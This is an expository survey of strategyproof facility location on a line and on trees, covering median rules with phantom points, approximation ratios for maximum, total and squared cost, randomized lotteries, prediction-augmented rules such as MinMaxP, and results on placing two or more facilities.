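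Under a strategyproof rule, an honest agent must receive the outcome it likes best in its option set, because otherwise some other report would give it a better one. Averaging the reports violates this condition. If two agents report 0.2 and 0.6, a third can reach any outcome from about 0.27 to 0.6. If its peak is 0.5, an honest report gives about 0.43, but a report of 0.7 gives exactly 0.5.

Under the median, with the same two reports, the third agent's option set is the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. If the third agent's peak is 0.5, the outcome is 0.5. If the peak is 0.9, the outcome is 0.6, the nearest point in the set. With both phantoms at 1/2, the option set is the single point 0.5, so the third agent cannot change the outcome.

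If a strategyproof rule uses only the peaks, option sets can't have gaps. Suppose an agent could reach a and b but nothing between them, and its peak was between them. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether the agent prefers a or b. The rule would have to give the same outcome whichever the agent preferred, so in one of the two cases the agent would gain by lying. Every option set is therefore an interval, and the agent gets the point of the interval nearest to its peak, which is the median of the peak and the two ends of the interval.

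With two agents on [0, 1], this is enough to prove the theorem. Let p be the outcome when one agent reports 0 and the other reports 1. Anonymity means p is the same whichever agent reports 0. Pareto efficiency means the outcome is 0 if both report 0, and 1 if both report 1.

- If agent 1 reports 0, agent 2 can reach the interval from 0 to p. With a peak at x₂, it gets min(x₂, p).
- If agent 1 reports 1, agent 2 can reach the interval from p to 1, and it gets max(x₂, p).
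- These two outcomes are the ends of agent 1's own option set when agent 2 reports x₂. Agent 1 therefore gets the point nearest to x₁ between min(x₂, p) and max(x₂, p), which is the median of x₁, x₂ and p.

So the rule must be a median with one phantom, p. For larger groups, Weymark proves the general formula by adding one agent at a time and applying the same argument to the added agent's option set. Moulin had left out many details of this proof and had proved the phantom theorem separately, while Weymark derives that theorem from the general formula.

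Later authors extended Moulin's results to several coordinates and to trees.

### Rules that use more than the peaks

Moulin assumed that a rule uses only the peaks. Dropping this assumption allows other strategyproof rules. For example, a town could allow only the two ends of a road as sites for a library and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody gains by voting for the end they like less. But the peaks don't determine the outcome, since two residents who both want the library at km 4 of a 10 km road may prefer different ends.

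This rule has a gap in its range, the set of outcomes it can produce. Weymark proved that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences uses only the peaks if and only if its range has no gaps. The proof that a rule with a gap must use more than the peaks resembles the argument about option sets. Suppose the range has a gap between a and b, and everyone's peak is at the same point in the gap. If everyone prefers a to b, a strategyproof rule must choose a, and if everyone prefers b, it must choose b. The outcome therefore depends on more than the peaks, which are the same in both cases.

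A Pareto efficient rule can't have a gap in its range, because it must choose any point that all agents agree is best. So a strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule uses only the peaks, and the theorem with n − 1 phantoms holds without Moulin's assumption. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson noticed the connection between gaps and peaks in 1994, and in 1997 Stephen Ching showed that continuity could replace Moulin's assumption. A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports never make the outcome jump.

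A choice between two options also appears when some agents want the facility close and others want it far away. An agent has *single-dipped* preferences if one point, the dip, is worst and outcomes improve with distance from it, as for people who live by the river and don't want a treatment plant near their homes. In *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences*, Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz (2023) studied groups in which the planner knows each agent's type but not their peak or dip. They proved that every strategyproof rule works in two steps. The peaks of the single-peaked agents narrow the choice to at most two sites, and the dips of the single-dipped agents then settle any choice that remains. The towns that pay for pipes can therefore have a say over a whole stretch of river, but the riverside residents can at most help decide between two sites.

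### Distance costs and rules with jumps

If an agent's cost is its distance from the facility, its preferences are symmetric around its peak, so the peak determines its whole ranking. Symmetric preferences are only some of the single-peaked ones, so a strategyproof rule has fewer manipulations to prevent. Some rules that are not strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences may therefore be strategyproof for symmetric ones.

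Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, showed that some rules are strategyproof when agents care only about distance but not when preferences can be asymmetric. A simple example has one agent and two possible outcomes. The rule chooses 1/4 if the agent reports 1/2 or less, and 3/4 otherwise. If the agent cares only about distance, reporting its true peak never gives it the farther outcome, so it has no reason to lie. But an agent with asymmetric preferences and a peak at 3/8 may prefer 3/4 to 1/4, and it can get 3/4 by reporting 7/8.

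They then found all the strategyproof rules for symmetric preferences. Each one starts from a rule given by Moulin's general formula. The designer may cut gaps out of that rule's range, as long as no threshold lies inside a gap. Whenever the original rule would choose a point in a gap, the new rule chooses the nearer end of the gap, so the outcome jumps from one end to the other as the original choice passes the middle.

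If the original choice is exactly in the middle of a gap, the rule must break the tie so that the outcome never moves left when an agent's report moves right. Even with three agents and the ordinary median, an anonymous rule has six admissible ways to break ties at each gap.

These rules are useful when some options are not available. Suppose a thermostat has only whole-degree settings, and the office rounds the median request to the nearest one. Requests of 19.3, 20.6 and 23 °C have a median of 20.6, so the setting is 21. If people's discomfort depends only on distance, nobody can gain by lying. But if the colleague who wants 20.6 would rather be slightly cold than slightly warm, and so prefers 20 to 21, they can bring the setting down to 20 by falsely requesting 20.2.

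The office can avoid this problem by asking each person for their favourite whole-degree setting and taking the median of the answers. Weymark proved that Moulin's theorem holds on any part of the line with at least two points, including the whole degrees. The colleague can then honestly ask for 20, and the rule no longer depends on symmetric preferences.

Requiring Pareto efficiency eliminates the extra rules. If all agents share a peak that lies in a rule's gap, the rule picks another point, although everyone prefers the peak. Massó and Moreno de Barreda concluded that the anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof rules for symmetric preferences are again exactly the medians with n − 1 phantoms.

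For a similar reason, a rule with gaps in its range can't have a finite approximation ratio. When all agents share a peak inside a gap, the lowest possible cost is 0, but the rule must choose another point and so has a positive cost. We can therefore ignore these rules when we look for the strategyproof rule with the best approximation ratio on the whole line.

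## How much efficiency does honesty cost when one facility is placed on a line?

If a group only wants to minimize total travel distance, it loses no efficiency by ensuring honesty, because the median minimizes that distance and gives no one a reason to lie. But the median can leave someone far away. If most of a town's houses stand at one end of a long road, the median puts the clinic at that end. A council that cares most about the resident with the longest journey would build halfway between the two outermost houses.

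Agents can manipulate this midpoint by exaggerating. If two agents have peaks at 0 and 1, the agent at 1 can report 2 and move the facility from 1/2 to 1, its own peak.

### The best ratio without a lottery

Several simple strategyproof rules guarantee a maximum cost at most twice the lowest possible. If the outermost peaks are a distance L apart, the midpoint has the lowest maximum cost, L/2. A facility anywhere from the leftmost peak to the rightmost is at most L from every agent, so its ratio is at most 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz use the leftmost report, but choosing the median or the peak of one fixed agent gives the same guarantee.

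They also proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose such a rule existed for two agents, and consider two profiles.

1. The peaks are 0 and 1. The lowest possible maximum cost is 1/2, so the rule must keep the maximum cost below 1. It must therefore build at some point y strictly between 0 and 1.
2. The peaks are 0 and y. By the same reasoning, the rule must build strictly between 0 and y. But if the second agent reports 1 instead of y, the reports are the same as in the first profile, and the facility moves to y, the agent's true peak.

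The second agent gains by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof. For larger groups, we can assume that y is at least 1/2, since otherwise the mirror image of the argument applies. We then put all the other agents at 1/2 in both profiles. They are never outside the interval between the two original agents, so the calculation doesn't change.

Every Pareto efficient strategyproof rule therefore has a ratio of exactly 2, so the median is no better than a dictatorship when judged by worst-case maximum cost.

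Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions*, studied maximum cost when the planner leaves out the z agents farthest from the facility. If z is less than half of n, the best ratio is still 2, which placing the facility at the (z + 1)th smallest report achieves. If z is half of n or more, no deterministic strategyproof rule has a finite ratio.

For total cost, leaving agents out makes the ratio worse. With an even number n of agents, z of whom are left out, the best ratio rises from 1 to n/(n − 2z). Suppose four agents have peaks at 0, 1, 2 and 2, and the planner leaves out one. The median rule builds at 1, where the three nearest agents have a total cost of 2. At 2, the planner would leave out the agent at 0, and the total would be 1.

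### A lottery with a ratio of 3/2

Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery over the leftmost report, the rightmost report and the midpoint, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, has a lower ratio. If the outermost peaks are 0 and 1, the maximum cost is 1 at either end and 1/2 at the midpoint. The expected maximum cost is

1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

The lowest possible maximum cost is 1/2, so the ratio is 3/2. Only the two outermost peaks matter here, so the same ratio holds on every profile except those where all the peaks coincide.

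The lie that helped an agent under the midpoint rule no longer does. Suppose the peaks are at 0 and 1. The agent at 1 has an expected cost of 1/2 if it is honest. If it reports 2, the possible sites become 0, 2 and 1, and its expected cost is still 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

If the rightmost agent exaggerates its position by d, the right-hand site moves d away from the agent's peak, which adds d/4 to the agent's expected cost. The midpoint moves by d/2, which lowers that cost by at most d/4. An agent between the two extremes faces the same trade-off, because its misreport changes the outcome only if it becomes the new leftmost or rightmost agent. If an outermost agent reports a position too far inward, both its own site and the midpoint move away from it.

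The lottery is also group strategyproof in the weaker sense. The outermost agents could both report positions closer to the centre, but whatever one gained, the other would lose. It is not group strategyproof in the stricter sense. With peaks at 0, 1/2 and 1, the outer agents can report 1/4 and 3/4, which keeps their own expected cost at 1/2 but lowers the middle agent's from 1/4 to 1/8.

Unlike the median, the lottery is strategyproof only under the assumption that cost is proportional to distance. If the second agent in the example above reports 2, the chance that the facility is exactly at its peak rises from 1/4 to 1/2, but so does the chance that the facility is a full unit away. An agent who mainly wants the facility exactly at its peak, and otherwise cares little how far away it is, would therefore misreport.

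### Why no lottery does better

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that 3/2 is the lowest ratio any strategyproof lottery can have. The proof uses two lemmas about two agents:

- **Lemma 3.6:** under any lottery, at least one agent has an expected distance of at least half the gap between the two peaks. This is because the two agents' distances always add up to at least the whole gap.
- **Lemma 3.5:** the expected maximum cost equals half the gap plus the facility's expected distance from the midpoint.

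First, suppose the peaks are 0 and 1. By Lemma 3.6, one of the agents has an expected distance of at least 1/2 from the facility, and we can assume it is the agent at 1.

Next, suppose the peaks are 0 and 2. The facility's expected distance from the point 1 must still be at least 1/2, because otherwise the agent at 1 in the first profile would gain by reporting 2. The midpoint is now 1, and half the gap is also 1. By Lemma 3.5, the expected maximum cost is at least 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, while a facility at the midpoint has a maximum cost of 1, so the ratio is at least 3/2. As before, any other agents can be at 1/2 in both profiles.

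These bounds settle the problem on a line. However, Hastings and Ivkov (2026) proved in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* that in high-dimensional space even lotteries cannot improve on a ratio of 2 by any fixed amount.

The answer is different if we measure fairness before the draw. In *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) calculate each agent's expected cost and then take the largest, instead of averaging the largest cost over the outcomes. By this measure, a coin flip between the leftmost and rightmost reports is optimal, with a ratio of exactly 1. If the outermost peaks are at 0 and 1, every agent's expected cost is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, where x is the agent's location, and Lemma 3.6 implies that no lottery can give both outermost agents less than this. The coin flip is also strategyproof, because a lie by an outermost agent can only move its own site away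 from it, and a lie by any other agent can only push a site further out.

The expected maximum cost seems the more relevant measure for a clinic that will stand for fifty years, and the coin flip has a ratio of 2 on that measure. If a club draws a new meeting place every week, the members' travel distances average out over time, and the coin flip treats them equally.

Placing the facility off the line can also improve on the ratio of 2. A radio mast, for example, can serve houses along a road without standing on it. *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms* (Gomes, Klumper and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the agents are on a line but the facility can be anywhere in the plane, the best deterministic ratio is √2, or about 1.41. This is lower than any lottery can achieve on the line.

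Suppose the outermost houses are at km 0 and km 10, and the rule places the mast level with the midpoint between them but 5 km off the road, which is half the distance between the outermost reports. Both houses are then about 7.1 km from the mast, compared with 5 km if it stood at the midpoint on the road. If the resident at km 10 claims to live at km 12, the mast moves to km 6 but also to 6 km off the road, so it ends up about 7.2 km from their house. Exaggerating brings the mast closer along the road, but also pushes it further off the road, which more than cancels the gain.

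### Squared distances

Total cost gives long journeys no extra weight, while maximum cost depends only on the worst-off agent. *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective* (Feldman and Wilf, 2011) studies a measure between these two, the sum of squared distances. The average of the peaks minimizes this sum, but agents can manipulate the average.

For the sum of squared distances, the best deterministic ratio is again 2, and the median achieves it. The two-profile argument also proves the lower bound here. With peaks at 0 and 1, the sum is 1 at either end and 1/2 at the midpoint, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must place the facility strictly between the peaks. The second profile then leads to the same contradiction.

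The best ratio with a lottery is again 3/2. Feldman and Wilf's lottery places the facility at the average report with probability 1/2 and otherwise at the report of an agent drawn at random. With peaks at 30, 40 and 50, the sum of squared distances is 200 at the average, which is the lowest possible, and 500, 200 and 500 at the three peaks. A random peak therefore gives an expected sum of 400, and the lottery gives 300, which is 1.5 times the lowest. The expected sum at a random peak is always exactly twice the lowest sum, so the lottery's ratio is 3/2 whenever at least two peaks differ.

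Both lotteries deter lies in the same way. Under Feldman and Wilf's lottery, an agent who exaggerates by d moves the average by d/n, which reduces its expected distance from the facility by at most d/(2n). But with probability 1/(2n) the lottery places the facility at this agent's own report, d away from its peak, which adds d/(2n) to that expected distance.

Feldman and Wilf generalized this idea using what they call boomerang mechanisms. These are deterministic rules under which any agent whose lie moves the facility ends up further from it by the full distance that it moved. Order statistics and dictatorships are examples. The designer assigns weights to several such rules. Half of the time, the designer uses one rule drawn according to the weights, and the other half, builds at the weighted average of the rules' outcomes. Every such lottery is strategyproof. The left-right-midpoint lottery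 puts equal weights on the leftmost and rightmost reports, while Feldman and Wilf's puts equal weights on n dictatorships.

The two lotteries have the same ratio for their own objectives, but neither can replace the other. Suppose 99 agents are at 0 and one is at 1. The left-right-midpoint lottery has an expected sum of squares of 37.5, while placing the facility at the average gives 0.99. For maximum cost, Feldman and Wilf's lottery has a ratio of 2 − 1/n, so in a large group it is hardly better than a deterministic rule.

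The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, studied the family of costs

(|y − x₁|ᵖ + … + |y − xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p ≥ 1.

The L_p norm of the agents' distances to the facility is total cost when p = 1 and approaches maximum cost as p grows. The median's approximation ratio is 2^(1 − 1/p), the best for any deterministic strategyproof rule, and it rises from 1 towards 2 as p increases. For p = 2 the ratio is √2, or about 1.41. For the sum of squared distances it is 2, because squaring the objective also squares the ratio. The median and the optimal location are the same under both objectives, so the higher ratio doesn't mean that requiring honesty leads to a worse location.

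Randomization does not always help between the two ends of this family. Feigenbaum and colleagues considered lotteries that choose with fixed probabilities among dictatorships, order statistics and the optimal location. They proved that, for any whole number p above 2, no such lottery has a lower ratio than the median for groups of every size.

### Equality

A group may also want its members to be about equally satisfied. Walsh measured inequality on the interval [0, 1] by the Gini index of the utilities uᵢ = 1 − |y − xᵢ|,

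G = (sum of |uᵢ − uⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n × sum of all uᵢ).

The index G is 0 when everyone has the same utility. Walsh proved that no strategyproof rule has a bounded approximation ratio for it. If two agents have peaks at 0 and 1/2, a facility at 1/4 makes G 0. A rule with a finite ratio must also achieve 0, so it must place the facility at 1/4. Likewise, it must place the facility at 1/2 when the peaks are 0 and 1. But then the agent at 1/2 in the first profile can report 1 and get the facility at its peak. Lotteries fail for the same reason.

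This result is so severe because any positive number is infinitely many times larger than 0. Walsh therefore also considered the complement, 1 − G, which a planner wants to maximize. Under this measure, the leftmost report has a ratio of n and the median has a ratio of 2. The midpoint-or-nearest rule, whose phantoms are all at 1/2, has a ratio of (n² + n)/(n² + 1), which is 6/5 for two or three agents and about 1.09 for ten.

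The ratio of 6/5 arises when the peaks are again 0 and 1/2. The rule places the facility at 1/2, so the utilities are 1/2 and 1 and the complement of the Gini index is 5/6, compared with 1 for a facility at 1/4. Walsh proved that no deterministic rule that is anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof can guarantee a ratio below 6/5. For two agents, such a rule is a median with one phantom. If the phantom is at 1/2, the worst ratio is 6/5, and moving it in either direction gives a worse ratio on some profile.

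Three rules that all have a ratio of 2 for maximum cost have different ratios for the complement. But both of Walsh's results use the same underlying measure of inequality, so whether equality looks impossible or achievable with little loss depends on how we define the ratio.

An objective that measures only equality can also rate a bad rule highly. *Learning-Augmented Facility Location Mechanisms for Envy Ratio* (Aziz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies the envy ratio, which is the utility of the best-off agent divided by that of the worst-off agent. The best approximation ratio for a deterministic strategyproof rule is 2, and a rule that ignores the reports and always builds at 1/2 achieves it. If everyone wants the facility at 0, this rule still builds at 1/2, yet the envy ratio is optimal because everyone is equally dissatisfied. Aziz and colleagues also found a strategyproof lottery with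 an approximation ratio of about 1.89, and proved that no such lottery can have one below 1.1125.

### Rules that use a prediction

The bounds so far assume that the planner knows nothing beyond the reports. In practice, the planner may be able to predict the best location from past data, although the prediction may be wrong. The *consistency* of a rule that uses such a prediction is its approximation ratio when the prediction is correct, and its *robustness* is its ratio when the prediction can be arbitrarily wrong.

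For maximum cost, Agrawal and colleagues proposed a rule called MinMaxP in 2022. It places the facility at the predicted location π if π lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at the report nearest to π. This is Moulin's median with all n − 1 phantoms at π, so it is strategyproof as long as the agents can't influence the prediction. If the planner based the prediction on the same agents' earlier answers, they might have had a reason to lie in those answers.

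When the prediction is correct, MinMaxP places the facility at the best location, so its consistency is 1. It always places the facility between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations, so its robustness is 2, no worse than the best deterministic rule achieves without a prediction.

The error η of a prediction π is its distance from the best location, divided by the lowest possible maximum cost. MinMaxP has a ratio of at most 1 + min(1, η), so a slightly wrong prediction raises the ratio only slightly. If the outermost peaks are at km 0 and km 10, the best location is km 5. A prediction of km 6 has an error of 1/5 and leads to a maximum cost of 6 km instead of 5, a ratio of 1.2. If the prediction is km 40, MinMaxP places the facility at km 10 and the ratio is 2.

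Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction*, proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee for any bound on the error. They also showed that MinMaxP is the only anonymous deterministic strategyproof rule with consistency below 2 and finite robustness, so a planner who wants such a rule has to use MinMaxP even if a consistency of 1.9 would be enough.

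Their proof first shows that such a rule must follow a correct prediction. Suppose the reports are 0 and 10, the prediction is 5, and the rule builds at 7. Under a deterministic strategyproof rule, an agent's report can move towards the facility without changing the outcome, as long as it doesn't pass the facility. So if the reports move to 3 and 7, the facility stays at 7. The prediction of 5 is still correct, and building there would give the lowest possible maximum cost, which is now 2. Building at 7 gives a maximum cost of 4, twice the optimum, so the rule's consistency is at least 2.

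Lotteries allow a trade-off between the two guarantees. *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami, 2024) proposed using the left-right-midpoint lottery with probability q and MinMaxP otherwise. Chan, Lin and Wang showed that the ratio is then at most 1 + q/2 + (1 − q) × min(1, η).

| Probability q of using the lottery | Correct prediction | Error of 1/2 | Error of 1 or more |
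|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

An error of 1/2 means that the prediction misses the best location by a quarter of the distance between the outermost peaks. MinMaxP has the best guarantee in the table if the planner expects a smaller error, and the lottery does if the planner expects a larger one. A planner who doesn't know which to expect can hedge by choosing q between 0 and 1.

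Balkanski and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule can improve on this trade-off. If a rule's consistency is 1 + δ, for any δ from 0 to 1/2, its robustness is at least 2 − δ, even if the prediction gives every agent's location.

Predictions are less useful for some other objectives:

- **Squared distances.** For every finite p above 1 in Feigenbaum and colleagues' family, MinMaxP is the only deterministic strategyproof rule with a consistency of 1 and a finite robustness, but its robustness gets worse as the group grows. If 99 agents are at 1, one is at 0 and the prediction is wrongly 0, the rule builds at 0. The sum of squares is then 99 instead of 0.99.
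- **Maximum cost with some agents left out.** Deligkas and colleagues proved that any deterministic strategyproof rule with a consistency below 2 has unbounded robustness, so a prediction doesn't help.
- **Envy ratio.** Aziz, Guo and colleagues found that the best deterministic rule with a consistency of α has a robustness of α/(α − 1). For α = 1.5, the rule builds at the prediction if it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise at the nearer of these two points. The ratio is at most 1.5 if the prediction is correct, but can be 3 if it is wrong.

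### Predictions on trees

Chan, Lin and Wang extended MinMaxP to trees, such as a river with tributaries. The location that minimizes the maximum cost on a tree is the middle of the longest path between any two agents. The extended rule places the facility at the predicted location if an agent is there or if there are agents in at least two directions from it. Otherwise all the agents are in one direction, and the rule moves the facility that way until it reaches an agent or a fork with agents on at least two branches ahead.

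For example, suppose the predicted location for a treatment plant is on a tributary with no towns, and the main river has towns both above and below the junction with the tributary. The rule then builds the plant at the junction. The plant would shift upstream only if all the towns downstream of the junction falsely reported locations on another side of it, which would move the plant further from those towns.

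The guarantees on trees are the same as on a line, with a consistency of 1, a robustness of 2, and a ratio of at most 1 + min(1, η) for an error of η. No deterministic strategyproof rule can do better on trees in general, because a line is a tree.

Adding a lottery helps much less on a tree than on a line. Chan, Lin and Wang combined the rule with a lottery by Alon and colleagues. The lottery builds at each agent's report with probability 1/(n + 2) and at the best location with probability 2/(n + 2). If the planner uses it with probability q, the consistency is 1 + qn/(n + 2) and the robustness is 2 − 2q/(n + 2). With ten agents and q = 1/2, the ratio for a correct prediction rises from 1 to about 1.42, while the ratio for a bad one falls only from 2 to about 1.92. On a line, q = 1/2 raises the first ratio by 0.25 and lowers the second by the same amount.

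## What changes when two or more facilities are placed on a line?

If there are two facilities, at y₁ and y₂, each agent uses the nearer one, so the cost to agent i is min{|y₁ − xᵢ|, |y₂ − xᵢ|}. The outcome is now a pair of points, and preferences over pairs are not single-peaked. For example, an agent at km 4 is equally happy with facilities at km 0 and 4 and with facilities at km 4 and 8, since both pairs put a facility at its location. The pair halfway between these, km 2 and 6, leaves the agent 2 km from the nearest facility, so the agent prefers either of the other two pairs to it.

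The plan that minimizes total distance splits the sorted list of peaks into two groups at the best place and builds a facility at the median of each. If the two groups were fixed, nobody could gain by lying, because each group would be using the median rule. But the reports also determine where the list is split.

*Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) shows how an agent can exploit this. Suppose four agents live at km 2, 12, 12 and 23. The first agent is 10 km from the middle two and the last is 11 km from them, so a planner minimizing total travel builds at km 12 and 23, and the first agent travels 10 km. If this agent claims to live at km 0, it appears to be 12 km from the middle two. The planner then builds at km 0 and 12, and the agent travels only 2 km.

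### The two-extremes rule

Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed a strategyproof rule that places two facilities, one at the leftmost reported location and one at the rightmost. The two outermost agents each have a facility at their own location, so they have no reason to lie. Any other agent can move a facility only by reporting a point beyond it, which pushes the facility further away. A coalition can't make all its members better off either, because moving a facility inwards requires an outermost agent to misreport, and that agent would no longer have a facility at their location.

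This rule can be very inefficient. Suppose one agent is at 0, n − 2 agents are at 1, and the last agent is far to the right. The rule places facilities at 0 and at the last agent's location, so each of the n − 2 agents at 1 is a distance of 1 from the nearest facility. Moving the first facility to 1 would leave only the agent at 0 without a facility at its location, and the total distance would be 1. With 100 agents, the total distance under the two-extremes rule is 98 times the minimum.

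The ratio is never higher than n − 2. The leftmost agent uses the left facility in the best plan. Any other agent who uses it can travel to that facility and then on to the leftmost agent's location. This route is as long as the sum of the two agents' costs in the best plan, so it is at most the plan's total cost. The same argument applies to the rightmost agent and the others who use the right facility. So under the two-extremes rule, n − 2 agents each have a cost no higher than the best plan's total cost, and the other two have a cost of zero.

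Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved only that every deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio of at least about 3/2, which left a large gap between the lower and upper bounds. Pinyan Lu and colleagues raised the lower bound to 2 in 2009 and to (n − 1)/2 in 2010. Fotakis and Tzamos then closed the gap in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (2012) by working out which such rules are possible.

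### Two extremes or a dictator

They prove that, for two facilities and at least five agents, any deterministic strategyproof rule with a bounded approximation ratio either always builds at the leftmost and rightmost reports or has exactly one dictator, an agent who always gets a facility at its own report. The two-extremes rule is therefore the only anonymous rule of this kind.

A ratio is bounded if it never exceeds some number, which may depend on n. This condition excludes some strategyproof rules. For example, with five agents, building at the lowest report and the middle one is strategyproof. But if four agents are at 0 and one is at 100, this rule puts both facilities at 0, so the total cost is 100 when it could have been 0. Whenever the agents occupy only two points, a rule with a bounded ratio must build at both.

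The theorem holds for maximum cost and every other measure in Feigenbaum and colleagues' family, as well as for total cost. For a fixed number of agents, these measures differ by at most a constant factor, so a rule with a bounded ratio for one of them has a bounded ratio for all of them.

A dictator doesn't make a lower ratio possible. Suppose the dictator is at 0, n − 2 agents are at 1, and the last agent is at n. One facility must be at 0. If the other is at 2 or further right, each agent at 1 is a distance of 1 from the nearest facility, for a total of n − 2. If it is to the left of 2, the last agent alone is more than n − 2 from the nearest facility. The best placement again has a total distance of 1, so the ratio is at least n − 2.

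Fotakis and Tzamos describe a rule with a dictator, adapted from a rule for the circle. It compares the dictator's distances to the leftmost and rightmost reports and builds the second facility on the side with the larger distance. It places that facility at the larger distance from the dictator or twice the smaller one, whichever is greater. Suppose the dictator is at km 10 and the outermost agents are at km 2 and km 20. The distances are 8 and 10, so the second facility goes 16 km to the right of the dictator, at km 26. The agent at km 2 can move the second facility to the left by claiming to live at km −1, but the facility then goes to km −10, which is further from this agent than the dictator is. This rule has a ratio of n − 1, slightly worse than that of the two-extremes rule.

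### How the proof works

The proof starts with two agents close together and a third far away. Suppose a rule has a ratio of at most 10 and the agents are at 0, 100 and 105. With facilities at 0 and 100, the agents' total distance to their nearest facilities is 5, so the rule's total can't exceed 50. One facility must therefore serve the agent at 0, and the other must serve the agents at 100 and 105.

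The second facility must also lie between those two agents. If it were at 107, the agent at 100 would be 7 away from it. By reporting 105 instead, this agent could leave only two occupied points, 0 and 105. The rule would then have to build at both, putting a facility 5 away from the agent.

The two nearby agents now face a one-facility problem. As in Moulin's theorem, the facility must be at the median of their two reports and a phantom p. But p may depend on which agent is isolated and on that agent's location.

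Fotakis and Tzamos then extended this description to three agents at any distances, and proved that p must be at one end of its possible range. Any value in between would create profiles in which two agents must each get a facility at their own report. The third agent could be arbitrarily far from both facilities, so the ratio would be unbounded. If the isolated agent is on the left and p is at the right-hand end, the second facility goes to the rightmost agent, as under the two-extremes rule. If p is at the left-hand end, the second facility always goes to the same one of the other two agents, who acts as a dictator.

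With three agents, a rule can still mix the two types. For example, it can use the two extremes if the first agent is to the left of the third, and otherwise treat the second agent as a dictator. Fotakis and Tzamos showed that no such mixed rule exists with five or more agents by replacing the three agents with three groups, each at a single point. They then extended the result to any number of points by induction.

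### Ways around the linear ratio

Fullerton and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, under which a lie may reduce an agent's cost, but only by a constant factor. The best ratio on the line still grows in proportion to n, but a constant ratio is possible if facilities can also be placed off the line, like the radio mast in the previous section.

The rule finds the pair of sites on the line that minimizes the agents' total distance to their facilities. It then moves each facility off the line by that minimum total divided by the number of agents the facility serves. An agent's distance to a facility is the distance along the line plus the facility's distance from the line, as on a street grid. The two moves together therefore add at most twice the minimum total, so the ratio is at most 3.

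In the example with peaks at km 2, 12, 12 and 23, honest reports put the first facility level with km 12 and 3.3 km off the road, so the agent at km 2 travels 13.3 km. If this agent claims to live at km 0, its facility is level with km 0 but 11 km off the road, and it travels 13 km. The lie shortens its trip by only 0.3 km instead of 8 km.

The difficulty also depends on the facilities being interchangeable. In *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces*, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2026) studied two different facilities, such as a school and a clinic. An agent's cost is its total distance from the facilities it wants. If the planner knows which facilities each agent wants and must choose two sites from a fixed list on a line, the best deterministic ratio is 7 for any number of agents.

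### Three or more facilities

With three facilities, building at the two outermost reports leaves one facility to place. Suppose there are four agents and the rule places it at the second report from the left. If the peaks are 0, 0, 50 and 100, the rule builds at 0, 0 and 100. The agent at 50 is then 50 away from the nearest facility, although building at 0, 50 and 100 would put a facility at every peak. Using the third report instead fails in the same way when the peaks are 0, 50, 100 and 100.

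Fotakis and Tzamos proved that for three or more facilities, no deterministic, anonymous strategyproof rule has a bounded ratio, even when there is only one more agent than there are facilities. The theorem doesn't exclude rules that treat agents differently. They also proved that on a star, where several roads meet at one point, no deterministic strategyproof rule for two facilities has a bounded ratio, even if it treats agents differently.

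### Lotteries for total cost

Lotteries perform much better. In 2010, Lu and colleagues proposed the Proportional mechanism, which builds the first facility at the report of an agent drawn at random. It then draws a second agent with probability proportional to that agent's distance from the first facility, and builds the second facility at that agent's report. Its ratio is 4 for any number of agents.

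Suppose one agent is at 0, 98 are at 1, and one is at 101. The agents' total distance to their nearest facilities is 98 under the two-extremes rule and 1 under the best placement. Under the Proportional mechanism, the expected total is about 2.95, because the mechanism usually places the first facility at 1 and then almost always places the second at 101.

An agent that exaggerates its distance from the first facility is more likely to get the second, but that facility is then built away from the agent's true location. Suppose the first facility is at km 0 and the two remaining agents are at km 4 and km −10. If the agent at km 4 reports its true location, it gets the second facility with probability 4/14 and otherwise travels 4 km, so it travels 2.9 km on average. If it reports km 6, the probability rises to 6/16, but it must travel 2 km even when it is chosen, so its average journey increases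 to 3.25 km.

No strategyproof rule was known to improve on the ratio of 4 until August 2026, when *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Ma and Peng, 2026) mixed the Proportional mechanism with a new one, Global Pair. Global Pair draws a pair of agents with probability proportional to the distance between them and builds a facility at each of their reported locations. It differs from Proportional only in the first draw, which favours agents who are far from the others. Each mechanism alone has a ratio of 4, but they reach it on different profiles. The table shows the ratios they approach as m grows. The mixture uses Proportional with probability 2/3 and Global Pair with probability 1/3.

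| Profile | Proportional | Global Pair | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| m agents at 0, one at 1/m², one at 1 | 4 | 3 | 11/3 |
| m agents at 0, m at 1, one at 2 | 3 | 4 | 10/3 |

In the first profile, the best plan builds at 0 and 1 and has a cost of only 1/m². A bad draw puts the facilities at 0 and 1/m², which leaves the agent at 1 far from both. Proportional is about twice as likely as Global Pair to make this draw, because Global Pair starts with the agent at 1 about half of the time and Proportional almost never does.

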